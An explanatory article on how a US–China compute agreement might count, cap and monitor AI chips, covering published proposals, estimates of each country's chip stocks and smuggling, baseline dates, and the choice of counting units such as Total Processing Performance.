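# Dividing compute limits and chip retrofits between countries with unequal hardware

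## What would a compute agreement require, and why do unequal chip stocks matter?

A compute agreement is a proposed international agreement under which countries would limit or monitor compute, the computing power used to train and run artificial intelligence. The idea borrows from arms control. Countries would count the specialised chips on which advanced AI depends, much as they count missiles and warheads under nuclear treaties, and would set rules for what the chips' owners may do with them. The published proposals come from research groups and centre on the United States and China, where most of the leading AI development happens. The two governments have not negotiated an agreement of this kind.

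The United States and China hold very different amounts of compute. They own different numbers of chips, and an American chip and a Chinese chip may differ several times over in computing power, so a rule that sounds equal ("each side cuts by a million chips") can reduce one side's compute far more than the other's. This inequality makes it harder to agree on what to count, how to divide a limit, how quickly to modify machines already running, and what to do when one side falls behind.

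### Chips, data centres and counting

An AI chip is a processor that performs huge numbers of simple arithmetic operations at once. Training or running an AI model consists mostly of such operations. The usual unit of comparison is the H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia. A figure in "H100-equivalents" gives the performance of another chip, or of a whole cluster, as a multiple of one H100's on a stated measure. An H100 costs about $40,000, according to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, so it is too expensive to put in a phone or an ordinary laptop. Hundreds of cheap consumer chips wired together are a poor substitute, because their limited memory and the delays in passing data between them make each one less useful than its arithmetic speed suggests.

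One H100 is not nearly enough to develop a frontier model. Developers install thousands of chips in a data centre, a building with the power supply, cooling and networking to make them work together. The largest data centres consume as much electricity as a power plant produces. Developers use the chips for training, which creates a new model, and for inference, which runs a finished model for its users. A government worried about more dangerous models will want to restrict training but may be willing to leave most inference unrestricted, and the proposals roughly follow this division.

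AI systems improve through more compute and better algorithms, the methods by which a model learns. Chips are easier to track than algorithms because they are physical objects with a manufacturer, a buyer, a location and measurable electricity use, while a researcher can copy an algorithm for free or carry it across a border in her head. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, base their case for verification on this difference. AI chips are also expensive and specialised, frontier development needs thousands of them, and they come from a concentrated supply chain.

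Counting chips doesn't capture improvements in algorithms. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that these improvements cut the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability by a factor of three each year, so a country with a constant stock of chips can train better models every year. Progress also comes in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the requirement by a factor of 7.2 by itself, or around two years of ordinary progress. Scher and colleagues propose restricting some AI research as well, and checking compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. They think this is manageable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. They may be right, but someone has to judge whether an interviewed researcher told the truth, and two governments that distrust each other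 will find it easier to argue over that judgement than over a chip count.

### The two fullest proposals

Scher and colleagues published the stricter proposal in November 2025. They work in the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival. The proposal aims to postpone artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, potentially for decades. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model). Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, while smaller ones would need neither. Some existing models already exceed the upper limit. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the Chinese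 model DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. Existing models could stay in use, but nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. An Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members, would govern the agreement. The coalition would use export controls and sanctions, and eventually more forceful disruption, against anyone who kept working towards superintelligence. The team acknowledges that the political will for this does not exist and suggests building up to the full agreement in stages.

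"AI 2040: Plan A", published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, is a year-by-year scenario of what the forecasting group thinks governments should do. Its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, set out the plan's four principles that month in an 80,000 Hours interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The United States and China would ban runaway, AI-driven acceleration of AI research, so that superintelligence arrives around 2040. They would make public what happens inside training data centres, while keeping customers' use of AI private. They would let several companies in several countries reach similar levels of capability. And they would keep the build-up reversible, so that each side would lose the compute it had added since signing if the deal collapsed. To make that loss credible, Kokotajlo suggests kill switches controlled by the rival, or new data centres in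 third countries (American ones in Mongolia, Chinese ones in Canada) where the rival could destroy them without starting a world war. The group gives Plan A, or something like it, a 5 to 20% chance of happening. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it.

The two plans treat a country with few chips differently. MIRI's limit on training is the same for everyone and low enough that a large chip stock helps little in making new models, though it still helps in running old ones. Plan A lets compute keep growing, so somebody has to decide how fast each side may grow. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the scenario's text but speaks only for himself in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), shows how quickly a modest difference compounds. If the American and Chinese economies started out equal and grew by 150% and 100% a year respectively,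 America's would be about nine times larger after ten years. In the scenario, governments respond by capping growth at roughly one doubling a year through tradable permits for compute and robots.

### Five obligations

The proposals would require countries to take roughly the same five steps: declare their chips, gather them in monitored sites, retrofit them, cap their number or use, and control the production of new ones.

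A compute agreement would start with declarations, because everything else depends on them. Each country reports which chips it has and where they are, and opens this declared stock to checking. New chips are fairly easy to track from the factory. Legacy chips, made before the agreement's requirements applied at the factory, are harder to track because they have already gone to thousands of buyers. Scher and colleagues would search for them with supply-chain records, mandatory reporting, monitoring of electricity use, whistleblowers, national intelligence and challenge inspections, in which one side demands to see a site it suspects. They do not trust voluntary declaration alone, since each government will assume that the other is hiding something. The AI Futures Project is more optimistic. Alexander reports that it estimates the two countries could trace 98.5% of existing chips, largely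 because giant data centres are hard to hide and manufacturers' customer records lead to most of the rest. 80,000 Hours cites a related estimate from the same project that about 99% of AI-relevant compute is in data centres large enough to declare. Both figures are the project's own estimates, and no inspectorate has yet tried to reproduce them.

Scher and colleagues argue that, with present technology, an inspector cannot tell how an owner is using a chip without knowing where it is and being able to reach it. Remote checks are immature and easy to evade, since an owner could decline to install the required software update. Scher and colleagues therefore set a limit of 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Plan A would have both countries move their chips into licensed data centres, which it calls "whitesites", and admit each other's auditors. This would disrupt a country with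 scattered chips more than one that keeps nearly all of its chips on a few large campuses and so has little to move.

Retrofitting a chip, server or data centre means adding monitoring or usage limits to it when it is already in service. MIRI's team would start with on-site inspectors and develop tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips themselves, because finer control would permit more uses with fewer visits. Alexander estimates that the monitoring technology for Plan A is one to two years from being ready. Kokotajlo lists kits that would confine a data centre to inference among the things engineers could usefully start building now. The cost looks small beside that of the data centres. 80,000 Hours cites single-digit billions of dollars for the initial hardware and perhaps an extra 0.1 to 1% on the price of each new site, though these are forecasts for equipment that nobody has yet installed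 at scale.

A cap can limit how many chips a country owns or how it uses them, and negotiators could easily misunderstand which one the other side means. MIRI's threshold limits use. A country may own any number of chips as long as they stay in monitored facilities and aren't used for forbidden training. Plan A limits both. It restricts use through a ceiling on AI capability, which both governments would raise at the same time and by the same amount, and it restricts quantity through tradable permits. Kokotajlo's interim suggestions for the United States include a cap on use, under which companies might have to devote 80% of their compute to serving customers and no more than 20% to research and development.

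Any declaration would soon be out of date unless new production were also controlled. The controls would involve few companies. *Introducing Plan A* names Nvidia and Huawei among the designers, and TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China among the manufacturers. Governments would order these companies to deliver only to licensed customers, and inspectors from both countries would check that they did. MIRI's team adds export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment for countries that stay outside the agreement.

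One might think that this last obligation makes the first three unnecessary, since new chips will soon outnumber the old. Scher and colleagues reply that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever proportion of the world's stock they form. If they are right, a hidden cluster that could train a dangerous model in 2026 is no safer in 2030 because the world has built many more monitored ones. (With better algorithms it is more dangerous.)

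### Where diplomacy stands

Talks between the two governments have so far not covered any of this. On 24 September 2026, China's commerce ministry announced that the countries had held their first dialogue on AI as part of their existing trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The outcome of President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington followed two days later. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) listed a standing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with its next round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents.

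US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side opposite Vice-Premier He Lifeng, said in November that he expected the two sides to exchange best practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Donald Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The governments set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* on 聯合新聞網, the website of Taiwan's United Daily News.

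The United States has meanwhile continued to treat chips as a matter of export policy. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent said that Nvidia's second-tier H200 was still the best chip that China could buy under licence, and that American laboratories had to keep their technological lead. Both the restrictions and Bessent's position are hard to reconcile with an agreement to count and limit both countries' stocks. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told The Straits Times that an arms-control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". The people who draft such treaties mostly accept this. Alexander defends publishing Plan A now by arguing that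 governments in a crisis adopt whatever workable plan is available.

### Country A and Country B

Estimates of real chip stocks are uncertain, and the arithmetic is easier to follow with two invented countries. Country A has a large stock of chips and Country B has a small one. A unit of compute can be read as one H100-equivalent.

| | Country A | Country B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 5 million | 4 million | 5 to 4 |
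| Compute per chip | 2 units | 0.5 units | 4 to 1 |
| Total compute | 10 million units | 2 million units | 5 to 1 |

A and B have nearly the same number of chips, but A has five times as much compute, so "the same obligation" means different things depending on whether it is measured in chips or compute. If each country retires a million chips, A loses 2 million units, a fifth of its compute, and B loses half a million, a quarter. If each instead retires a million units of compute, A gives up 500,000 chips and keeps nine-tenths of its compute, while B gives up 2 million chips and loses half of its compute. An equal percentage cut seems fairer, but it preserves A's fivefold advantage for as long as the agreement lasts, and B may well object to that.

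Unequal hardware also affects the more routine obligations of declaring and retrofitting chips. Inspectors and engineers handle chips one at a time, or one server at a time, so the work depends mainly on how many there are. B has four-fifths as many chips to process as A, but processing them brings only a fifth as much compute under monitoring. Per unit of compute, B must modify four times as many chips. The threshold of 16 H100-equivalents in MIRI's exemption for small clusters equals 8 of A's chips or 32 of B's.

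The difference in hardware could damage trust most by letting A hide more compute than B. Suppose that inspectors find 98.5% of the chips in each country, the figure that the AI Futures Project hopes for. The missing 1.5% amounts to 75,000 chips in A, or 150,000 units of compute, and 60,000 chips in B, or 30,000 units. Whether B should mind depends on what makes hidden compute dangerous. Kokotajlo's team argues that a covert project on smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones, so relative size matters. On that view A's hidden chips are still the more serious, since they equal 7.5% of B's total compute, while B's equal 0.3% of A's. If Scher and his co-authors are right that the absolute amount matters, B can simply object that the same inspection standard lets A hide five times as much. To limit A to 30,000 hidden units as well, inspectors would have to find 99.7% of its chips.

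## How large are the American and Chinese chip stocks?

The real gap is wider than the fivefold gap between Country A and Country B. At the end of 2025, American companies owned at least 15.7 million H100-equivalents of AI compute. Chinese companies owned about 1.1 million, or 1.8 million including a mid-range estimate of smuggled chips. Outside researchers estimated these figures from company accounts, indictments and press reports, and the true Chinese total could be 50% higher. An agreement would need firmer numbers, because every percentage cut or ceiling is calculated from a baseline, the stock each country held on a chosen date.

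### Three ways of counting

Most published figures go back to Epoch AI, a research group that keeps open data on AI hardware. According to its *Methodology*, the group uses each chip designer's revenue and average prices to estimate how many chips it has sold, then divides those chips among the buyers. Nvidia has said several times that its four or five biggest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. Financial analysts have estimated how much each of them buys, and Epoch AI checks those estimates against the customers' capital spending. Sales to China are easier to isolate because Chinese companies bought nearly all of the A800, H800 and H20 chips, which Nvidia designed to stay within American export controls.

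This method gives a world total of 20.2 million H100-equivalents. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how inspectors might find hidden data centres, divides this total into 15.7 million owned by companies Epoch AI can name, 1.12 million owned by Chinese companies, and 3.36 million owned by others. The named companies are all American. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) lists them as the big technology and cloud companies and Elon Musk's xAI.

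The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. That is three times China's known stock, so in absolute terms the American baseline may be less certain than the Chinese one. Mistakes are also easy to make at this scale. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) recorded that the group had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "other" category. This error had inflated the world total by about a million H100-equivalents, nearly as many as China had legally bought or made.

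A second method uses customs records and domestic production to estimate where chips end up. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports an October 2026 estimate that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. That is a ratio of about 7 to 1 by location, not ownership.

The third method, looking for the data centres, is the least complete. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI's map of large sites covers only 15% of the world's AI chips. Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography*, which uses another Epoch AI survey, puts 77.6% of the capacity of 482 computing clusters in the United States and 10.8% in China. These shares resemble the customs figures, but that may be a coincidence. The Federal Reserve (2026) treated the Chinese figures in its chart of Epoch AI's site data as lower bounds, because they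 include only verified systems and China discloses little about the rest.

### China's legal and domestic chips

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, divides the stock by how China obtained each chip. It uses Epoch AI's sales figures for Nvidia and Huawei and adds nine smaller Chinese designers. Huawei is the only Chinese company among the five designers tracked in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. The table shows ChinaTalk's estimates alongside a separate estimate of smuggling from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The researchers think each true figure is 90% likely to lie within the interval shown.

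| How China gets the compute | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports, mostly Nvidia | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | ChinaTalk |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | ChinaTalk |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | ChinaTalk |
| Smuggled chips | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million | Epoch AI |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million | ChinaTalk |

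Nearly half of the legal imports are H20s. Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million of them, but each has only 15% of an H100's arithmetic speed, so they total 224,000 H100-equivalents. About 1.25 million Huawei Ascend chips supply more than three-quarters of the domestic compute. ChinaTalk warns that nobody has independently tested whether Chinese chips match their specifications.

Including the rented chips, ChinaTalk's total is 2.8 million, with an interval from 1.8 to 4.8 million. In a companion piece for ChinaTalk, Nick Corvino instead estimated the total from how much compute China would need to train and run its models, and also got about 2.8 million. The match may be partly luck, because Corvino's estimate assumes that 20% of China's chips are working at any given moment, and he considers anything from 10 to 30% plausible. At 10% his answer would double to 5.6 million, and at 30%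 it would fall to about 1.9 million.

A speech on the website of China's National Data Administration, which a reader of ChinaTalk's article pointed out, put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. That equals about 1.6 million H100s if the speaker meant 16-bit arithmetic and 0.8 million if he meant 8-bit, so even an honest declaration could be ambiguous by a factor of two.

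### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI estimated smuggling in two ways. The first starts with the diversions from the legal supply chain that prosecutors or journalists had alleged in 2024 and 2025, which total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up almost nine-tenths of that. American prosecutors accuse several employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware, and Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported about 50,000 more chips than Nvidia catalogued at its sites. Epoch AI discounts such allegations somewhat, then assumes that investigators have detected about a quarter of all diversion, though it allows for a range of 10 to 80%. This gives a median estimate of 530,000 H100-equivalents.

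For the second method, Epoch AI multiplies the estimated number of dealers inside China (38 to 150 in 2024) by the volume each might sell, then adds an allowance for buyers who don't use dealers, which gives 700,000. Combining the two estimates produces the median of 660,000 and the interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The interval is probably too narrow, because averaging two uncertain estimates shrinks the spread, as Epoch AI acknowledges, and some of the same chips may appear on both routes. The estimate broadly agrees with earlier work, but this is weak confirmation. CNAS (2025), a study by a Washington think tank, put the number of chips smuggled in 2024 at about 140,000, but Epoch AI borrowed much of its resale method from that study. Trade statistics offer more independent support, since China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia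 recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

The next table adds the interval to the 1.12 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI attributes to legal sales and Huawei. The last column divides the 15.7 million that the named American companies own by China's stock.

| Smuggled compute | China's stock | Smuggled share | American multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 1.12 million | none | 14 |
| 290,000 | 1.41 million | 21% | 11 |
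| 660,000 | 1.78 million | 37% | 9 |
| 1.6 million | 2.72 million | 59% | 6 |

If China declared only its legal stock, the covered share (the fraction of its compute under the agreed monitoring) could be between 41% and 79%. Even the high end is far below the 98.5% that the AI Futures Project hopes to trace. The project relies partly on customer records, which list the wrong buyer for smuggled chips.

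### Yearly additions

The gap in new chips is larger than the gap in stocks. Epoch AI's *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026) estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, and that Nvidia will make 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much more powerful, so its output equals 23 million H100-equivalents and Huawei's equals 880,000, less than 4% as much. Google also adds to the American supply with its own chips, called TPUs. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which supplies them, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026.

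Production differs from acquisition because Nvidia sells worldwide and China has sources besides Huawei. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 480,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China in 2025. China may also import more chips legally now that Washington has approved sales of Nvidia's H200, a decision McGuire opposes in *China's AI Chip Deficit*. But if 72% of Nvidia's 2026 output stays in the United States, the same share as for all compute since 2022, the country would add more than 16 million H100-equivalents that year. That is more than the named American companies owned at the start of the year.

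China cannot easily catch up, partly because export controls keep out the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. SMIC, which makes chips for Huawei, therefore fits about half as many transistors into a square millimetre as TSMC does for Nvidia. Huawei can compensate by using larger pieces of silicon or putting more of them in each package, but a larger piece is more likely to contain a defect.

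The tighter limit for now is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before American controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects these to run out in 2026. Only about 240,000 of this year's 1.5 million Ascend chips will use Chinese HBM. Another 750,000 will use slower memory, and the rest depend on stockpiled or smuggled HBM.

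Epoch AI forecasts that Huawei, using only Chinese HBM, would make about a million H100-equivalents in 2028, around 1% of Nvidia's output. Chinese memory factories should have expanded a great deal by then, but Nvidia's chips will do about nine times as much arithmetic per gigabyte of memory. Epoch AI also tried two generous assumptions. If Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories could supply, its 2028 output would still be only 11% of Nvidia's. If Chinese memory production grew eighteenfold by the end of 2030, Huawei might make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year, which is less than Nvidia is making now. These are one group's forecasts and depend on factories that don't yet exist, but they would have to be wrong by a very large factor for the ranking to change.

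### Companies and sites

Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, or about 14 million H100-equivalents. Google alone held about 5 million, more than ChinaTalk's central estimate for all of China, including rented chips. Washington could bring most of the American stock into a declaration by giving orders to these five companies. It is less clear how many companies Beijing would have to deal with, because Epoch AI puts all Chinese buyers in one category.

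American and Chinese data centres also differ in size. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a large Chinese data centre in Inner Mongolia with 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts of power for its computers. Epoch AI estimates that this is 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the SpaceX site in Tennessee. That implies Colossus 2 holds nearly 1.2 million H100-equivalents, about as much compute as Chinese companies had legally acquired in total by the end of 2025.

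Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably detect data centres above 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, but may miss smaller ones. Sixty-six buildings just under that size could hold all the smuggled compute in Epoch AI's median estimate. Nobody knows whether the owners have spread it out this way. Some of it probably sits in large, well-known data centres, but one Chinese dealer told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time.

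### Does an offshore chip count by location, owner or user?

Suppose the American company Oracle owns a chip in Johor, Malaysia, and rents it to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. (ChinaTalk names a ByteDance and Oracle cluster in Johor as the biggest variable in its estimate of rented compute.) A count by location assigns the chip to Malaysia, a count by owner to the United States, and a count by user to China. Epoch AI publishes all three kinds of count. Its customs estimates go by location, its *AI Chip Owners* by owner, and its *AI Chip Users* by the developer that uses the compute.

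Counting rented chips by user changes the ratio about as much as smuggling does. It raises ChinaTalk's figure for China from 1.8 to 2.8 million. If every rented chip belonged to one of the named American companies, it would also lower their total from 15.7 to 14.7 million, and the ratio would fall from about 9 to 1 to about 5 to 1. The rented figure is the least certain in the estimate. ChinaTalk asked the four big American cloud companies what share of their compute serves Chinese firms, but none would say. Another analysis, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, could only narrow the amount available to Chinese companies to between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents.

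Counting chips by location suits inspectors, who have to visit the building and need the host government's permission. But if Malaysia stayed outside the agreement, either side could put chips there and leave them out of its count. Ownership changes slowly and appears in company accounts, though joint ventures and shell companies can obscure it, and Epoch AI assigns owners without strict legal criteria. Counting by use best fits the agreement's purpose, since the danger comes from whoever trains the model, but use is also the easiest to change. A Chinese company can end a lease in a month, and the American restrictions of 16 November, which cover rented chips abroad, may already have altered the count.

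Chinese companies can probably use distant rented chips for large training runs, because the chips in a run exchange data mainly with one another and can all be in Johor. ChinaTalk doubts this because of the delay in sending data over long distances. If ChinaTalk were right, rented chips would matter less.

A sensible rule would probably combine the three. Limits on stocks could follow ownership, a training run could count against the country of the company that orders it, and the host country would have to admit inspectors. China gains from a large count that includes everything it rents if each ceiling is a percentage of the baseline, but from a small count if both sides face the same absolute ceiling.

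### Penalties or amnesty for smuggled chips?

Epoch AI points out that selling export-controlled chips is legal inside China, so dealers and buyers there have little to fear from Chinese courts. A company might still keep quiet about its chips, because declaring them could lead American investigators to its suppliers and bring sanctions on the company itself. Penalties would give it another reason to hide them. Smuggled chips are among the most powerful in China. Epoch AI's estimates imply that they average 1.4 H100-equivalents each, compared with about 0.6 for the chips Huawei is making this year.

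A full amnesty for smuggled chips would reward breaking American law by enlarging China's baseline by several hundred thousand H100-equivalents, perhaps by more than a million. It would also give smugglers a strong incentive to move chips faster once they heard that negotiators were discussing it.

The incentives look better if the agreement grants an amnesty for possessing smuggled chips but not for supplying them. American prosecutors could still pursue the people who diverted the chips, while Chinese companies could keep the chips they declared. Negotiators would still have to decide whether declared chips raise China's ceiling. Suppose each side may keep as much compute as its baseline. If smuggled chips don't count towards the baseline, an honest declaration would require China to switch off 37% of its compute, by Epoch AI's median estimate, so it would be tempted not to make one. If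 they count in full, smuggling will have raised the amount of compute China may keep. A compromise would let declared chips run under monitoring but exclude them when calculating any later growth. Companies would then have a reason to declare and little reason to smuggle more, provided that the offer covered only chips that arrived before a cut-off date. It is unclear whether Congress would accept even a partial amnesty.

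### Which date?

Chip stocks are growing so fast that a baseline can change greatly within a few months. Using satellite images and other evidence, Epoch AI estimates that the Horinger site had 19,000 H100-equivalents in early March 2026, 41,000 in May and 81,000 in August. Huawei's baseline at this site would be less than a quarter as large if it were set in March rather than August.

For the two countries as a whole, a later baseline date favours the United States. The ratio of American to Chinese stocks was about 9 to 1 at the end of 2025, using the median estimate of smuggling. It would pass 10 to 1 by the end of 2026 if the United States added 72% of Nvidia's 2026 output and China added Huawei's output and as much smuggling as in 2025. This rough estimate leaves out Google's chips on the American side, and legal imports and the smaller designers' chips on the Chinese side. If limits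 are percentages of the baseline, China should therefore want an early date.

A future date, including the day of signature, would encourage both sides to buy chips while they could, and the United States would acquire far more. In three months, at this year's rate, American buyers would receive about 4 million H100-equivalents from Nvidia, a quarter of what the named companies owned at the end of 2025. Huawei would make 220,000 H100-equivalents, about an eighth of China's stock. Construction would slow a rush somewhat, since buildings at Horinger have taken about two years to go from an empty shell to nearly full operation, but a company can buy chips first and store them. The agreement would have to state whether a chip counts on delivery or once it is running, a difference of weeks or months in Epoch AI's data.

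Setting the baseline at a past date removes the incentive to rush to buy chips before the agreement begins. The end of the last quarter before the governments announce negotiations would be a reasonable choice. Few companies would have built up their stocks in anticipation, and Nvidia's accounts would cover the period, though Huawei would have to open its accounts. Each country would still declare every chip it held when the agreement began, and inspectors would monitor them all, but chips bought after the baseline date would not raise the country's ceiling.

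Using a past date has drawbacks. Companies that bought chips in good faith after that date would lose some of the use of them, and at present growth rates, even a year-old baseline could leave out half of a country's compute. Owners of smuggled chips would have an incentive to claim that the chips arrived earlier than they did. A chip's model provides a partial check, since nobody can have owned a chip before Nvidia released it. Averaging several past quarters would make any single date less important, but it would disadvantage whichever side's stock had grown faster, at present the United States.

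## What unit should an agreement count in?

Once the parties fix a baseline date, they still have to agree on what to count. The choice of unit can change the ratio between two countries' chip stocks as much as any uncertainty about smuggling. The most workable unit is probably processing speed at one fixed level of numerical precision, stated in H100-equivalents, with a separate limit on how fast chips can read their memory. Inspectors would still count individual chips, and electricity use would serve as a check.

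### Converting four chips

A chip calculates faster but less exactly when it uses fewer bits to store each number. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Engineers call the 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit formats FP16, FP8 and FP4, and a speed figure means little without the format.

Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip reads data from its memory. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the chip has to read the model's parameters again for each token. The arithmetic units are idle for much of that time, so bandwidth usually limits how fast a chip can run a model. In training, the chip applies each parameter it reads to many pieces of text at once, so processing speed is usually the limit. Bandwidth can also matter in training, because some methods have the model write large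 numbers of practice answers.

Most of the figures below come from *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a report by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. It lists the B300's specifications for a server of eight chips, so the table divides them by eight. It describes Huawei's Ascend 910C by comparison with Nvidia's H200 (an H100 with better memory), which has 32% more processing power and 50% more bandwidth. The H20's bandwidth comes from Nvidia's specifications. TPP, or Total Processing Performance, is the speed multiplied by the number of bits.

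| Chip | 8-bit speed (trillion operations a second) | TPP | Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) | Speed in H100s | Bandwidth in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 4.0 | 0.15 | 1.2 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 3.4 | 1 | 1 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 1,500 | about 12,000 | 3.2 | 0.76 | 0.9 |
| Nvidia B300 | 4,500 | 54,000 | 8.0 | 2.3 | 2.4 |

The H20 is awkward to count because Nvidia slowed down its arithmetic for the Chinese market but left it with very good memory. This makes it a poor chip for training but better than the H100 for much of the work of running models. The H20s that Chinese companies own are equivalent to only 224,000 H100s by arithmetic speed but about 1.8 million by memory bandwidth, which is as many as the mid-range estimate of China's entire stock measured by speed.

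Now suppose that an American company owns 100,000 B300s, and a Chinese company owns 100,000 H20s and 100,000 Ascend 910Cs.

| Unit | American company | Chinese company | American multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 100,000 | 200,000 | 0.5 |
| Memory bandwidth, in H100s | 235,000 | 212,000 | 1.1 |
| Power | 190 megawatts | over 160 megawatts | under 1.2 |
| 8-bit speed, in H100s | 227,000 | 91,000 | 2.5 |
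| TPP, in H100s | 341,000 | 91,000 | 3.8 |
| Speed in each chip's fastest format, in H100s | 682,000 | 91,000 | 7.5 |

Depending on the unit, the American company's stock is either half as large as the Chinese company's or seven and a half times as large, even if every figure is accurate. The H20s make up a sixth of the Chinese total by speed and more than half of it by bandwidth.

Analysts already make conversions like these. CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) took one forecast that China would make 300,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2026 and another that Huawei would make 600,000 plus 100,000 of a newer chip. It converted both into H200s by TPP and averaged them to get 390,000. The rate of 0.76 in the first table gives nearly the same answer. The two forecasts differ by more than a factor of two, so the choice of unit mattered less here than the uncertainty about production.

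### Chips, launchers and warheads

The number of chips would be the easiest unit for inspectors to check, since they can read serial numbers and compare them with a register. China's stock looks larger in this unit than in any other, because its chips are weaker on average.

A limit on chip numbers would also be the easiest to get around. IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) describes the B30A, a chip Nvidia planned for China with half the silicon and memory stacks of a B300 and roughly half its performance and price. Two B30As can do about the same work as one B300, but they would use up twice as much of the limit. Designers would therefore put as much silicon as they could into each package. An owner could also replace every H20 with a B300 and get fifteen times the processing speed without changing the count.

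Nuclear negotiators ran into this problem in 1972. In SALT I, the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of launchers for their strategic ballistic missiles, as Scher and colleagues note in discussing precedents. These launchers were silos and submarine tubes, which satellites could count. The agreement did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, and both countries were learning to fit several, each aimed at a different target. A country that replaced a single-warhead missile with a three-warhead one could hit three times as many targets from that silo without adding a launcher. The number of warheads therefore grew greatly during the freeze. START, signed in 1991, limited each side to 6,000 warheads as well as 1,600 missiles and bombers.

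Counting chips works when the chips are identical. For example, in January 2026 American officials capped sales of each approved chip to China at half the number of the same product shipped to American customers.

### Total Processing Performance

The United States has used a measure of processing performance in its chip export controls since 2022. The current legal definition appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). (The bureau is the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls.) It is based on the multiply-accumulate, a step in which the chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third. By industry convention that counts as two operations, so

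TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulates per second) × (bits in the longer of the two numbers multiplied).

An H100 scores 990 × 16 = 15,840 at 16 bits and 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 at 8 bits. The two results nearly match because halving the bits doubles the speed. This makes the measure useful for comparing chips that use different formats. If a chip scores differently in different formats, the highest score counts. Exporters also have to ignore any acceleration that depends on skipping zeros in the data, which can roughly double a chip's advertised speed.

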